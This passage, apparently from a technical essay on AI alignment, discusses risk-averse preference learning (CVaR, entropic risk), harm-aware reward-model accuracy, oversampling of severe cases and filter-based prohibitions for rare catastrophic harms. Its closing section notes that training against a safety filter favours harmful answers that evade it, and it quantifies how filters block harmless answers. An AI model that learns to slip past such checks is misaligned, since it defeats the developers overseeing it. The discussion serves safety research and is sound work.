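A developer who judges answers by their worst tenth of outcomes chooses the cautious answer, which leaves users about 1.5 units worse off on average. They are worse off in every conversation where the disaster would not have happened. With $\alpha=10\%$, the direct answer is acceptable only if the injury is smaller than 197, whereas the limit is 1,997 when the developer uses the ordinary average.

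The calculation assumes that the developer knows the injury is worth −500. If she uses a saturated score that puts it only 4.6 below quick relief, the direct answer scores higher than the cautious one even over the worst 1% of outcomes. She would have to narrow the objective to the worst 0.23% before the cautious answer scored higher, and she would know to do that only if she already knew how rare the injury was.

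*RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues, 2024) adapts CVaR to systems that act over many steps and learn from comparisons of whole trajectories. The developer considers the worst share of complete trajectories in the static version, and the worst share of possible outcomes at each step in the nested version. With $\alpha=10\%$ and six risky steps in a row, the nested version can amount to planning for a one-in-a-million run of bad luck.

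Zhao and colleagues' theory shows why learning about rare events takes so much data. For the nested version, the bound on the value lost during learning grows with $1/\sqrt{w}$, where $w$ is the probability of reaching the rarest relevant situation. If $w$ falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000, reaching the same average loss takes about 10,000 times as many episodes, and they prove that some problems are this hard. The bound for the static version doesn't contain $w$, but it grows with $1/\alpha$, so going from the worst 10% to the worst 0.1% also takes about 10,000 times as much data.

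In a toy problem with four situations and three actions, the method lost less value than two rival methods. It also controlled a simulated running robot well. The smallest share in the toy problem was 5%, and results became more variable as $\alpha$ fell, so the experiments provide little evidence about disasters. The theory also assumes that the developer knows the exact curve relating differences in value to choices, which avoids most of the difficulty of measuring how bad a harm is.

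Zhao and colleagues cite answers that harm only a minority of users as a reason for caution. But their model uses a single reward function for everyone, so its worst outcomes are the trajectories that happen to get the lowest reward, rather than the outcomes for the worst-affected group.

### Preference games that count bad losses

Nash learning trains a policy to win as many comparisons as possible against a rival. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, make the objective also depend on how those wins are distributed. Suppose one answer wins 90% of the time against three quarters of the rival's answers and 10% of the time against the rest, while another wins 65% of the time against all of them. The first has the higher average, 70%, but CVaR with $\alpha=25\%$ counts only the worst quarter, where the first wins 10% of the time and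 the second 65%, so it favors the second. Horwitz and colleagues also use entropic risk, which gives gradually more weight to worse results instead of counting only a fixed share of them.

The researchers trained language models on a dataset that labels helpfulness and three levels of harm. A trained model won on a prompt only if an AI judge preferred its answer to the opponent's and a cost model rated that answer safer. The table shows the average win rate on the worst eighth of 100 prompts.

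| Training objective | Random prompts | Safety and preference conflict | Most severe | Low severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 27.1% | 33.8% | 57.2% | 50.8% |
| Entropic, moderate | 30.8% | 37.1% | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| Entropic, strong | 37.1% | 40.3% | 60.9% | 53.6% |
| CVaR, worst quarter | 36.8% | 37.2% | 56.5% | 49.4% |
| CVaR, worst eighth | 30.8% | 34.2% | 56.8% | 48.6% |

Horwitz and colleagues conclude that the method improves the worst cases without reducing average performance, and they found no statistically significant drop in how often the judge preferred its answers. Only one of the four variants supports the stronger claim that the method helps everywhere. The other three did slightly worse than ordinary training on the most severe prompts. The worst eighth of 100 prompts is also only 12 or 13 prompts, and the figures for random prompts have reported margins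 of 8.5 to 12.3 points.

There are other drawbacks. The trained models' answers varied less in quality from one attempt to the next, which is useful for safety but may also mean less variety. In the theoretical bound for entropic risk, the amount of data needed grows with $e^{4\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the degree of risk aversion. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 2 multiplies the data needed by about 55, if nothing else changes.

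The main experiments concern variation among the rival's answers, which isn't one of the three kinds of spread. The same framework can apply caution across groups of raters, which would address disagreement. Even then, it can't reflect how bad a disaster is, because a win rate can't fall below zero.

### Which errors a developer should look for

A test that counts all of a reward model's errors equally is a poor guide if only some of them do damage. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) propose a "harm-aware" measure of accuracy in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They call an error harmful if it slows or misdirects training, whether or not it could hurt anyone.

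Their measure ignores a wrong ranking if the reward model scores the worse answer below the policy's current average, because training generally does not make such answers more likely. If the average is 2, the error doesn't count when the reward model gives a bad answer 1 and a good one 0.5, but it does count when the scores are 3 and 2.5. A second version also weights each comparison by how likely the policy is to write the two answers.

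Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and checked which accuracy measure best predicted how much the language models improved. The new measure usually did better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Weighting by probability did not help consistently.

Shang and colleagues classify errors on improbable answers as benign because they barely affect training. A developer worried about disasters would want almost the opposite weights, since a rare answer can still matter if it does enough harm. For example, an answer that appears once in 100,000 conversations and does 10,000 units of harm causes an average of 0.1 units of harm per conversation.

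The classification is also consistent with the earlier example, in which training raised an answer's probability from 1 in 100,000 to 18%, because the two assume different lengths of training. The example describes the ideal policy at the end of training, while the theorem covers a limited training time and requires the answer's initial probability to shrink exponentially as that time grows. With typical constants set to 1, the theorem guarantees that the error changes the policy by at most one percentage point only if the answer's initial probability is below about 1 in a million. If training lasts twice as long, this limit falls to about 1 in 24 billion.

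Some reward model errors are beneficial. If a mediocre answer is common at the start, training can settle on it and take a long time to find a better one, so scoring the mediocre answer too low helps the policy find the better one sooner. In medical advice, the mediocre answer may be the cautious one, such as "ask a pharmacist." Scoring it too low is beneficial only if the reward model correctly scores the answers the policy finds instead.

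### Sampling severe cases on purpose

A developer can write prompts that invite disastrous outcomes and show raters 250 severe cases in a set of 25,000. A random set of that size would have only a 22% chance of containing any. Writing such prompts is the most direct way to make sure that the reward model's training data includes severe harms, and it reduces uncertainty about the score where mistakes do the most damage.

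Showing raters more severe cases doesn't reveal how bad the harm is, because the score saturates no matter how many they see. To measure severity, the developer would still need raters to choose between gambles, and would have to correct for the extra weight they may give to rare harms.

Oversampling can also make a system too cautious. In the example, severe cases are 1,000 times as common in the data as in real use, so fitting them well may make the system less accurate on ordinary answers. The usual statistical correction divides the weight of each severe case by 1,000. But the 250 cases together then count for only a quarter of one ordinary comparison, so they again have almost no influence on what the system learns. No neutral weight exists, so the developer has to decide how much accuracy on ordinary cases to give up for accuracy on severe ones.

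Horwitz and colleagues tested a related method that gives more weight in training to whichever severity group is doing worst. It improved results on severe prompts compared with ordinary training, but by less than their preference games did. Their results also suggest that flagrant cases are not the hardest, since the ordinarily trained model won 57% on the worst severe prompts but 27% on the worst random ones. Horwitz and colleagues attribute the difference to the clearer training signal from explicit violations. Prompts that look harmless but have a dangerous answer may therefore be a better use of raters' time, though they are harder to invent. Sampling of either kind is also limited to disasters the developer has thought of.

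### Fixed prohibitions

The remaining option is to rule out some answers regardless of how highly the reward model rates them. For example, a separate filter could block any answer that appears to give a fatal dose. No gain in helpfulness can then outweigh a small chance of the disaster, and the developer doesn't need to know exactly how bad the disaster is.

A filter also makes mistakes, and when disasters are rare, it can block many harmless answers for each disaster it prevents. Suppose it blocks 99% of disastrous answers and 0.1% of harmless ones. In 10 million conversations with 100 disastrous answers, it stops 99 of them and also blocks about 10,000 harmless answers. If each user whose harmless answer is blocked gets a cautious answer worth 1 instead of a direct answer worth 3, the false alarms lose 20,000 units of value, or about 200 per disaster prevented. If the filter blocked 5%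 of harmless answers, the loss would be about 10,000 units per disaster prevented.

Given these numbers, to justify a prohibition with the more accurate filter, the developer only has to know that the disaster is more than about 200 units worse than the cautious answer. That is hardly in doubt for a death, and a few choices between gambles could confirm it. For a moderate injury, the same filter might do more harm than good, so she would need to estimate how severe the injury is.

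The strongest objection to a prohibition is that it applies even where breaking it would be better. A rule against stating high doses could endanger a patient who needs an unusually large one and can't reach a doctor. Exceptions help, but each one requires the kind of judgment about probabilities and harms that the rule was supposed to avoid. A rule also covers only what its designers foresaw, and it works best for harms that are visible in the text.

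The developer must also decide whether to use the filter during training. If the policy loses reward whenever the filter blocks an answer, it will give fewer disastrous answers overall. But training also favours the disastrous answers that get through, so the filter may miss far more than 1% of those that remain. A second filter, not used in training, could catch some of them and would give the developer an independent measure of how many the first one misses.
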